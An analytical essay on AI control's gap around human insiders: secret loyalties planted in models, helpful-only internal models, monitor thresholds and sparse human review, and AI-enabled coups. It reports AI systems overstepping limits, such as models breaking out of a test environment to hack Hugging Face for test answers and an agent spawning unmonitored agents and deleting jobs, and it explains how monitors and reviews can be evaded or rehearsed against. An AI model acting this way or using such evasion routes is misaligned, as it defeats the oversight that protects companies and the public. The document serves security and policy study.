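# Insider misuse and secret loyalties as a gap in AI control

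## What AI control is and who operates it

AI control is a family of safeguards meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if the system is trying to cause it. AI companies apply these safeguards to models they cannot prove will behave well, including models used internally to work on the company's own code. People build the safeguards, run them and can switch them off. One of those people might use a powerful model for forbidden purposes, tamper with its training or monitors, or give it a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

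### How a model is made and put to work

A large AI model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training software sets them by running examples through the network, measuring the mistakes and adjusting the weights to reduce those mistakes. The finished weights are stored in a file and determine how the model behaves. A person who can copy that file can run the model elsewhere, and one who can alter it can change the model's behaviour.

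The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers and data workers first collect, clean and filter the training material. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model with further training on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks judge to be good and penalises bad ones. This stage needs less computing power but a great deal of human labour, and developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Engineers then connect the finished model to tools, content filters and an interface.

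A model's first users are often the company's own staff. Anthropic apparently used its Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Some models are never released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) singles out the models that do "privileged tasks": AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that support this work. A model that does these tasks helps to shape its successors. Claude models already write a large majority of the code that enters Anthropic's production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which covers the risk report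 Anthropic published that August.

Outsiders see little of this. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what developers should reveal about the deployments themselves.

### Working with a model that may be compromised

In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) treat control as the last of four ways to protect an AI system from secret tampering. In the other three, a company seeks assurance during development by securing its infrastructure, checking its training data, and examining the model itself. With control, the company accepts that it may never be certain the model is uncompromised, uses it anyway, and tries to detect and block harmful behaviour as it happens. Banerjee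 and Aarne compare this to "zero trust" in network security, where a network keeps checking every user and device, including those behind the firewall, which older networks trusted.

In practice, AI control means watching the model, restricting it and isolating it. A monitor (a program, often another AI model) checks what the model does and flags or blocks suspicious actions. It may also read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they act. The company restricts the model by giving it narrow tasks and few permissions, and isolates it by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that contains any damage. If the monitor catches something serious enough, the company can retire the model.

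A model can be "compromised" in two ways. It may be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals that its developer never intended and that arose by accident in training. Or a person may have planted the behaviour, for instance as a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. Control is supposed to work in both cases because it is based on what the model does, regardless of how the behaviour arose. It therefore offers some protection against a model that an insider has tampered with, but whether it protects against the insider is a separate question.

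Banerjee and Aarne call control the least developed of their four approaches, but companies have started to practise it. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and automatic "offline" monitoring of the company's coding agent, which checks records afterwards without holding up the work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the later Claude Mythos Preview, also covers monitoring of training, including the training data, and red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) of the systems that monitor reinforcement learning.

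### One blocked change, and the people behind it

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an engineer asks a coding agent, a model with tools for editing and running code, to speed up the program that loads training data. The agent works in a sandbox on a copy of the code and proposes a 200-line change. Most of the lines do what the engineer asked for, but four remove a log that records which files went into each round of training.

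A monitor reads the proposal and gives it a suspicion score of 83 out of 100. This is above the company's threshold of 70, so the software holds the change in a queue for review. A reviewer notices the missing log, finds nothing in the engineer's request that would explain it, and blocks the change, so the live code stays as it was. The agent may have dropped the log because logging is slow, or because it had something to hide. Much of the appeal of control is that it can prevent the harm without anyone having to determine the model's motives.

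Go through the case again, though, and at every step there is a person whose good faith it took for granted.

The people who trained the agent shaped its behaviour by selecting and filtering the data, running pre-training, and deciding which outputs post-training would reward. Some are contractors, and many are not senior. Banerjee and Aarne observe that junior researchers and engineers have direct access to the training pipeline, data and weights, and that their actions attract less notice inside the organisation than an executive's would.

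Other people built the monitor. They chose the scoring model, wrote its instructions and decided which kinds of misconduct to test it on. The deleted log scored 83 because one of them had anticipated deleted logs. Monitors have gaps even when their builders are careful and honest. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The builders are presumably best placed to know where such gaps are.

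Then somebody set the threshold. If agents at the company propose 10,000 changes a week and the reviewers have time to read 100, the threshold has to be high enough that only about one change in a hundred exceeds it. A threshold of 70 would send the change in the example to the review queue, but with a threshold of 90 it would go into the live code without a human reading it. Choosing the threshold is partly a staffing decision.

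The reviewer is the most visible of these people and perhaps the easiest to overrate. A reviewer who is tired, or who wants a flagged change to go through, can approve it, and the record will show that somebody examined the flag and cleared it. How much human review takes place is mostly unknown outside the companies. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what proportion of changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews, and by what method, and they include this in the four disclosures that should come first. Outside those four, they also propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models, and at what level of seniority, so that outsiders can assess insider risk.

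Some people can grant exceptions to monitoring. Every monitoring system needs a few, since testers have to send dangerous requests to a model to see how it responds, but an exception can accidentally cover much more than intended. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with weak screening.

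When Anthropic later had a model search all of that traffic, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The episode is therefore evidence of a gap in safeguards, but not evidence that anyone exploited it. Anthropic itself concluded that similar problems it didn't know about had become more likely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes controls, still under construction, to keep employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". That wording covers only accidents, and an employee who runs such agents on purpose is a harder problem.

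Finally, before the agent touched any code, a person or committee decided that this model could work on the training pipeline with these permissions, and that the weights on the servers were the ones that had passed the tests. For this decision, Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorisation (a rule that more than one person must approve), an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorised saved copy, and a log of who approved it, what testing took place and how the model is supposed to behave. Their recommendations do not show what companies actually do. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews that would examine them.

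The six roles are training the model, building the monitor, setting the threshold, reviewing the flags, granting exceptions and approving deployment. AI control does not require a different person for each, and in a small team one engineer could plausibly hold three.

### What an insider is

Personnel security, the discipline of protecting an organisation from the people it trusts, is much older than AI control and has its own vocabulary. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person "who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Martin once ran the British government's agency for protective security, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. To them, trust means giving someone access to things the organisation values, such as data, people, infrastructure or its reputation. An insider exploits that access or intends to.

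Official definitions differ over how much intent to require. The same British agency, now called NPSA, long defined an insider as a person who exploits legitimate access "for unauthorised purposes", or intends to, but has since revised the wording. In the United States, CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* also counts complacent and unintentional acts. The faulty setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms, described above, could therefore count as an insider problem in the American sense, although nobody betrayed anyone. Martin and Mercer use a scale from deliberate to unwitting. The people at the deliberate end matter most for AI control because they can adapt when someone tries to stop them.

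Deliberate insiders may be self-motivated, recruited or coerced. Self-motivated insiders act alone, for reasons such as grievance, ideology or money. Recruited insiders work for someone outside, typically a hostile state, and Martin and Mercer consider those recruited and directed by a capable outside power to have the greatest potential for harm. Coerced insiders act under pressure, and large debts, for example, can leave a person open to it. They may have no wish to hurt the organisation, so looking for resentment or extreme views would be a poor way to find them.

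States are already seeking American AI technology by recruiting insiders, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and through remote hiring fraud, in which applicants use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs. The same document cites a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. In what appears to be the same case, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says the engineer's alleged aim was to start his own AI company there. Both accounts may well be right, and a real person can be hard to assign to one kind of insider. The TrojAI report also mentions an intern, about as junior as an insider can be, who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code, though it acknowledges that information about the case is limited.

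Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders formed hostile plans only after they joined, which limits what checks at hiring can achieve. Insiders also tend to gather more access than their role requires, sometimes deliberately and sometimes through "privilege creep", where people keep old permissions after changing jobs. For example, an engineer who moves from the monitoring team to the training team may keep access to both teams' systems. Because capable insiders hide what they do, the known cases understate the true number by an unknown amount.

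*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those who cooperate with a state's intelligence service. In the invented case, the monitor, the threshold and the reviewer stopped a bad change because everyone responsible for these safeguards wanted it stopped. They might not have stopped it if one of those people had been hostile.

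## Why safeguards against a scheming model do not bind the people who run them

The argument that AI control leaves a gap around its own operators has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI control treats the model as the adversary and the people who operate it as trusted.
2. Operators can alter the model, the monitor, or the rules that decide what happens after a flag.
3. A safeguard does not hold a person who is free to alter it.

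Therefore AI control does not hold an operator who turns hostile.

### How far the premises hold

A "zero trust" network trusts nobody, including staff. When Banerjee and Aarne apply the idea to AI, they withdraw the presumption of good faith only from the model, and people still review its work. They do worry about hostile staff, but their advice to strengthen insider threat programmes comes under a different heading, the security of infrastructure.

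The same split exists in government, but in reverse, with rules written for people and not for AI models. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) found that most American rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or to "personnel". An AI model with access to a classified network therefore falls outside many of these programmes, even though Pistillo and colleagues consider its risk "functionally indistinguishable" from a human insider's.

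In practice, safeguards against a model and safeguards against the people who run it overlap. A monitor that reads a coding agent's transcripts also reads what the employee typed to the agent, so it gathers evidence about people even if no one intended that. *AI-enabled coups*, an essay on how a small group might seize power with AI, finds a lot of overlap between the measures that help against such a group and those that help against AI takeover, such as monitoring AI activity and stopping insiders from tampering with training. The premise is right about what control assumes, but a company may well add safeguards that control does not require.

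In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee thinks that the most senior operators can alter the safeguards. He says that executives and technical leads at the leading companies have direct access to training infrastructure, can bypass security and monitoring requirements, and can use helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This is his own assessment and he doesn't document it, but some company disclosures are consistent with it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, agents at OpenAI have started deployments with the monitor off, and Anthropic has conceded that there are simple ways to switch off its own monitoring. If an agent with staff-like permissions can run without the monitor, an employee with the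 same permissions presumably can too.

However, altering the model is less useful to an attacker than altering the monitor or the rules. Somebody who can change only the model still faces a working monitor, which is the situation control was built for. Large IT departments often keep system administrators away from the logs of their own actions. Where an AI company does the same, a lone engineer may be unable to both misbehave and erase the evidence. The premise then holds only for people acting together, or for somebody senior enough to override the separation.

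The last premise depends on what "free" means, since an engineer may be able to change a monitor but not to do it unseen. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*, an essay comparing planted motives with accidental ones, points out that a human attacker has to tamper with the training pipeline from outside. Defenders control that point of entry, and tampering there leaves traces in logs, data, saved weights and code history. Scheming that arises by accident in training involves no outside tampering, so it may leave no comparable traces.

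AI control does not stop an operator who can alter the monitor or the rules. Only the prospect that someone else will notice and respond might restrain that person, and this depends on staff, records and penalties that are not part of AI control itself.

### A scheming model and a hostile employee

Companies protect themselves from customers and from employees in different ways. A bank has millions of customers, any of whom might be a thief, so it relies on software to limit what they can do. The app will not let a customer open someone else's account, even if no employee notices the attempt. The bank's database engineers need much wider access, and no fixed rule can separate all of their legitimate commands from all of the harmful ones. The bank therefore relies on their colleagues to review code and co-sign sensitive commands. This is workable because there are few engineers, and one caught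 probing the defences can be fired or arrested.

AI agents inside an AI company may need something like an engineer's access to do an engineer's work, and there are far more of them than there are people to watch them. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. How much access agents need is open to dispute, because a company can split a job among several agents with narrow permissions and make each one ask before it opens a file, which few human engineers would tolerate.

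Hostile employees are a much smaller group. Banerjee estimates that there are perhaps 500 to 2,000 people whom a planted loyalty might serve, counting all technical insiders with access to training infrastructure at the leading companies. These people have different interests, and most would presumably report a plot they came across. But thousands of agents may run on the same weights, in which case they all share any bad disposition in those weights, though a correction also reaches all of them.

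Banerjee and Aarne's table of threat actors gives both the insider and the misaligned AI "direct internal access" to training infrastructure and data, but the two face different limits. An insider is limited by their own permissions and expertise, while a model is limited by the environment it runs in, which the company designs. The company can deny the model private notes and unmonitored messages and can read its chain of thought, whereas an employee has a phone, friends and a computer at home. Banerjee compares the model's position to that of a sleeper agent permanently wired to a brain scanner, with a team watching the readings, though he adds that a superintelligent schemer could potentially get past any such arrangement.

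That home computer matters because the attacker can practise on it. As *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* explains, an attacker who knows which audits a company will run can keep refining an altered model until it passes them, using hardware the company never sees. The training process that produces accidental scheming is not informed by the audits. Pistillo and colleagues note that blocking monitors generally stop single actions, after which agents can and do keep looking for workarounds at machine speed. A model that is already scheming can therefore practise too, but against the live defences, where each attempt may raise a flag. Private practice helps only to the extent that the attacker's copy of the defences is accurate, which gives the staff who build the monitors and audits an advantage over other staff.

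Defenders can use punishment more effectively against people than against a misaligned AI. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the consequence for a detected insider, and retraining, modification or decommissioning for a misaligned AI. A person can lose their career and freedom. In a simple model, where c is the chance of detection, L the loss from punishment and G the gain from success, an attempt has a negative expected value when c × L is greater than (1 − c) × G. If the gain equals the loss, any chance of detection above 50% is enough. If the gain is 100 times the loss, the chance of detection has to exceed 99%.

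Deterrence works much better against an employee with a grudge than against somebody who hopes to control a superintelligent system. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* suggests that many attackers would accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of a superintelligence loyal to them. The legal basis for prosecution is also not fully settled. Banerjee and Aarne think that the American Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has applied it to an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.

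Catching a person also does more lasting good than catching a scheming model. A company that traces a planted loyalty to one researcher can dismiss that researcher and train again with more confidence. If it catches a model that became a schemer by accident, the next training run may produce another for the same reasons. Banerjee concedes that the advantage is less clear when a state backs the insider, because the state can try again with somebody else.

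A model with a secret loyalty already has a human ally in its principal, the person or group it serves, who may bring money, authority and legal protection, whereas a model with a goal nobody shares has to deceive people or pay them. Human insiders can recruit colleagues or work for a state, but each additional person might expose the plan. Banerjee expects insiders to rely on AI instead. He thinks planting a sophisticated loyalty will probably be too hard for one researcher without substantial AI help, and that the natural approach is to direct one of the company's own automated researchers to do it. If so, one employee could attempt what would otherwise take a group, with little risk that an accomplice will confess.

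This does not make human insiders worse adversaries than scheming models in general. They are fewer and easier to deter, and Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. But several of his reasons assume that the defender is independent of the attacker, and a company can hardly dismiss a culprit who makes its firing decisions.

### What a better monitor can achieve

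Some invented numbers show how the two dangers add up. Let q be the chance, over some period, that an insider defeats the whole control scheme and causes serious harm. Let s be the chance that the model schemes, and m the chance that the safeguards miss it when it does. If an insider defeats the scheme, the quality of the monitor no longer matters. If no insider does, which has a chance of 1 − q, harm requires the model to scheme and the safeguards to miss it. So:

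Total risk = q + (1 − q) × s × m

Suppose q is 0.01, s is 0.2 and m is 0.1. The model's part of the risk is 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.020, and the total is about 0.030. The table shows what happens as the safeguards improve and everything else stays the same.

| Chance that the safeguards miss a scheming model (m) | Risk from the model | Risk from the insider (q) | Total risk | Insider's share |
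|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0198 | 0.01 | about 0.030 | about 34% |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.01 | about 0.012 | about 83% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 100% |

Making the safeguards ten times better cuts the total risk by a factor of only about 2.5, and perfect safeguards would still leave a risk of 1%. With these numbers, the insider accounts for more than half of the total risk once m falls below about 0.05. Below that value, halving q reduces the total more than halving m does.

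Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and q is especially hard to estimate because it combines many small chances. If 1,000 people had the necessary access and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it this way, q would be about 0.01. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, q would be about 0.095, and the total would be about 0.11 even with the original safeguards. To estimate q, a company would need to know how many people could defeat the scheme alone, which it could at least count, and how likely each of them was to try and to succeed.

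The two dangers are also less separate than the formula suggests. If an insider plants a loyalty in the model but cannot tamper with the monitor, the case belongs with s and m, because the safeguards could still catch the model. If the chance of such an attack were 0.01 and the safeguards missed one in ten, it would add only about 0.001 to the total. The safeguards might do worse, since the insider could have rehearsed against them, but they would still be worth having. The total cannot fall below q, but monitoring that also flags what employees ask agents to do might reduce q itself.

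### How many people an insider has to get past

Insiders have traditionally risked being caught by their colleagues. For example, a programmer who wanted to slip something harmful into shared code normally needed another programmer to approve it, and the reviewer might ask questions. As companies hand more of their research to AI agents, people do less of this checking.

The best public figures on review rates come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Pistillo and colleagues compile them. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Because the monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, Pistillo and colleagues estimate a total of roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. On that estimate, people read one in every one or two million. OpenAI's own reporting implies that between 1 and 10 in every 100,000 of its internal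 coding agents' sessions went to review.

Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and they count only the review of flagged transcripts, not any ordinary code review that people still do. The 50 are not a random sample, because automatic filters and AI-written summaries narrow down the flags first. If the choice were random, an insider whose agents set off ten flags in a week would face about a 1 in 200 chance that a person would read any of them. With filtering, a blatant case probably has a much higher chance of being read, and a subtle one may have a lower chance.

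For an honest company facing a scheming model, the main problem with this arrangement is that people may not be able to review flags fast enough. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read them all, though they could plausibly speed up in an emergency.

Hundreds of employees may work alongside the agents without ever seeing the relevant transcript, so an insider has to get past only the few people who review the final selection and the few who maintain the filters and summaries before it. An insider who is one of the maintainers may not need to deceive any reviewers, because they never see a transcript that the filter drops. Nobody outside the companies knows how good the reviewers are. Apollo Research has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real agent records, but Pistillo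 and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who follow those monitors. Anthropic said that it had not run extensive evaluations of its summarising and human review steps.

A rule that two people must approve a sensitive action can restore the missing witness, but it helps less if the second person relies on an AI agent to explain the decision. In a recent trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent was covertly promoting 86% of the time. The trial concerned research judgements and did not involve a hostile colleague, so it is only suggestive here. Still, an insider who controls the agent that prepares a proposal might have a good chance of getting an honest colleague to approve it.

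There is a serious argument that these safeguards do constrain insiders. Automated monitors can read far more than human reviewers, don't get bored, and have no debts or friendships for an insider to exploit, although they can share blind spots with the agents they watch. Agents also produce records. Banerjee points out that an insider who uses an automated researcher must give it instructions in something close to ordinary language, with enough detail to direct the attack. He concludes that defenders could concentrate on those messages, which are much easier to understand than the work of a very capable AI.

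This argument seems persuasive for an engineer whose messages go to a separate team, but less so for the executives and technical leads who, in the same essay, can bypass monitoring. With automation, fewer people witness what an insider does, but there is a longer written record. Whether the company is better off depends on who can read, filter or delete that record.

### What control was meant to do, and what it still does

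People who work on control could object that it was never meant to stop humans. Banerjee and Aarne's scheme gives that job to infrastructure security, which includes access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider threat programmes. On this view, control should not be faulted for leaving insiders to other safeguards, because every security department divides its work in this way.

This objection is correct as a defence of the research field, and assuming trusted operators is useful when studying whether a monitor can catch a model. But a company that cites its control measures as a reason to believe its AI is safe also needs safeguards against insiders, and those are weak. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four of their approaches, including infrastructure security, significantly underdeveloped, and leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders.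 The gap therefore remains in the company's overall safeguards, even if control research isn't responsible for closing it.

A more substantial objection is that control limits the damage even after an insider has corrupted the model. A secretly loyal model still has to act to serve its principal. If a sound monitor blocks every flagrant action, the model can take only subtle, low-stakes ones, such as slanting a summary or recommending the less useful of two experiments. This protection works even if nobody discovers the loyalty, and it is probably the best reason to think control has some value against insiders.

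How much these safeguards help depends on what the insider can control. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton et al., 2026) lists a hostile state and an executive at an AI company among the possible principals of a secretly loyal model. A state whose only recruit works on training data may be able to corrupt only the model, in which case the monitor would still confine it. An executive who can also order an exception to monitoring could end that confinement when it is most needed.

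Even a sound monitor can miss actions that look small but have large effects. Banerjee expects that a secretly loyal model's best strategy would be to behave well for a long time and pass its loyalty on to its successors. It might do so through a modest change to training data that resembles thousands of legitimate changes, and a monitor that judged each action by its immediate effect could let it through. The confinement prevents this kind of harm only if somebody also checks what the agents contribute to the next model. The amount to check is growing. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

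## Staff who misuse unrestricted internal models

Some models inside AI companies will do almost whatever a user asks, so an employee with access to one can ask it for something harmful. The employee does not have to tamper with the weights, the training data or the monitor. The model is not scheming, because it is doing what the employee asked.

### Why companies keep models that do not refuse

To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a company has to test a version that will answer. If the model refuses, testers learn how well it refuses but not how much it knows, and a determined user might later trick it into revealing that knowledge. Evaluators therefore often work with helpful-only versions, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Anthropic cites the same reason for giving outside cyber evaluators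 and some early partners models with reduced safeguards, and adds that the partners need them for defensive security work.

A released model has two kinds of safeguards. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. A helpful-only model lacks refusal training, and a company can run any of its models without classifiers by changing a setting.

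In *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote that employees got helpful-only models, while the public got more restricted versions some months later. They added that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them a little further) during ordinary research, and that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules. So more people can obtain an unrestricted model than have formal permission to use one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi describes how a few outside contractors also gained access, through a flaw that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

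### What companies disclosed in 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that guardrail-free versions of two models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for that test. Anthropic made a similar admission about Claude models that hacked three companies during testing. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that internal models also often haven't gone through much safety testing.

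These break-ins show capabilities an insider could use, though they are not insider misuse themselves because nobody ordered them. A model that can break into another company to cheat on a test could presumably do it on request, and an employee could choose a more valuable target.

They also show that oversight was thin where unrestricted models were most common. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. It began the investigation that uncovered its three incidents after OpenAI disclosed its own.

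Another episode in Anthropic's report comes closer to the insider case. As thezvi recounts, an employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which ran unmonitored and without asking permission because of old instructions. Staff found out because the agent deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by mistake. An insider who took care not to break anything might have gone undetected for much longer. Anthropic conceded in the report that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of such clusters. By the end of August it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and had cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights.

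Formal risk assessments have been slow to address the problem. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* assessed the danger from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4, which excludes cases where a malicious user directs an obedient model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that companies report on insiders as well as misbehaving AI, and assess the means, motive and opportunity of each. A helpful-only model gives an insider much of the means, and a gap in monitoring provides the opportunity. But under the proposal, companies would share the insider indicators mainly in confidential reports to regulators, so the public might learn little even if every company adopted it.

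### How AI could remove the need for human cooperation

One employee with an unrestricted model might mount a serious cyberattack or help a foreign state steal the weights. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a larger threat, a coup in which a small group, or even one person, uses AI to seize control of a state. They think the most likely culprits are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which was well beyond the models of April 2025. Of the three risk factors they identify (secret loyalty, open loyalty and exclusive access), only the first involves tampering with a model.

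Coups need a great deal of cooperation. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who holds that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most go along with whoever seems to be winning. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, so plotters rarely get started. Even a coup that succeeds at first may not last. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through society.

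Suppose a president wants to defy a court and clear the protesters who gather as a result. Today the order passes through officials, police commanders and soldiers, any of whom can refuse, stall or call a journalist. The president needs their cooperation, which rules out the most brazen orders. Now suppose AI systems become good enough to do these jobs, and the government adopts them because they are cheaper or because a rival country has done so. The scruples of the people they replace would no longer restrain the president, and whether anything else does depends on how the developers and the government have specified the AI's behaviour. If the systems put the president's instructions first, they will carry out the order.

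Strikes by the public have little force where machines do the work, and the president's own allies lose their leverage because AI can replace them too. Davidson and his co-authors therefore expect that a ruler who came to power this way could be unusually hard to remove.

### Open loyalty

An AI workforce with an open loyalty puts its leader's orders first. Nobody has to hide this loyalty, because the leader can claim a legitimate reason for it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine an AI company that builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but legal orders, including some that could prepare the way for a coup.

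In their military example, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

Neither leader needs to be planning a coup at the time. Executives and presidents generally want their orders followed, and they have real authority. It is also hard to write down what an AI should do when, for instance, two branches of government disagree about what the law requires. When time is short, "obey the person in charge" is an easy rule to adopt. Davidson thinks current American law might permit a robot army that simply obeys the president, although he believes this would go against the intent of the Constitution.

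### Exclusive access

If everybody had equally capable AI, a small group that used it to gain power would face opponents who had it too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to become concentrated, first among companies and then inside them.

The rising cost of training may leave only a few companies able to compete. AI that speeds up AI research could then widen the leader's advantage, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Inside a company, managers will probably restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities, as they should, but a chief executive could demand an exemption, citing productivity, and ask not to be monitored, citing legal liability. Researchers whom AI has replaced would no longer need access. A handful of leaders might then command the whole AI workforce.

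That workforce could be very large. The three estimate that by 2030 a project might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. A copy running around the clock would work about five times as many hours as a person, so this would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate is speculative, but the argument would still hold if it were too high by a factor of a thousand.

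Anthropic has no current plans to release a model known only as Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. This is an example of the first kind of concentration, in which a company has a model that outsiders lack, but it is not evidence that only a few people within Anthropic can use Model 2.

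### What an employee can do and what takes an executive

| Step | Ordinary employee | Executive or head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an unrestricted model for help with a crime | Yes, with access to one | Yes |
| Remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning | Yes, if technical and able to train the model | Yes, by instructing staff |
| Work without monitoring | Only by finding a gap | Can demand an exemption |
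| Devote a large share of the computers to a private project | Unlikely | Yes |
| Decide whose orders the AI workforce puts first | No | Yes |
| Replace staff with AI | No | Yes |
| Limit the strongest model to a few people | No | Yes |
| Put openly loyal AI into the army or civil service | No | A head of state can; a company leader needs a government's consent |

An employee can do serious harm with the first three steps, but cannot carry out a coup without authority over other people's work. The steps that need an executive also look more innocent, because a company might have good reasons to replace staff or restrict a dangerous model, and a dishonest leader could give the same explanation as an honest one.

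### The comparison with AI takeover

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of advanced AI, after AI takeover. He thought an extra hour of work might do more good on coups than on takeover because so few people work on coups. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as his estimate for AI takeover, but called the number "very made up".

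His main reason is that a coup requires no unusual motives. Many people want more power, and some of them will control very capable AI by default. By contrast, very few people want to kill everybody with an engineered virus, and nearly all powerful people want to stop them. In a coup, powerful people may be the ones who need to be stopped. He also expects the effects to last, since a ruler with loyal AI would not depend on successors or supporters. And a coup does not require anyone to have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

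Davidson reached the 10% by treating some developments as likely, such as a very small number of companies building the strongest AI, and two further steps as less likely. A leader has to decide to do something egregious, and the plan has to work. He suggested 40% for each, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, above the 10%. He added that the total should perhaps be higher because a company leader and a head of state are separate routes to a coup. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

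These are one researcher's guesses, and they cover coups involving either secret or open loyalties. The comparison also depends on his estimate for AI takeover. Someone who puts takeover at 50% could accept his estimates for coups and still consider coups a much smaller risk. Even so, coups could deserve attention if hardly anyone is working on them.

### Objections and the authors' replies

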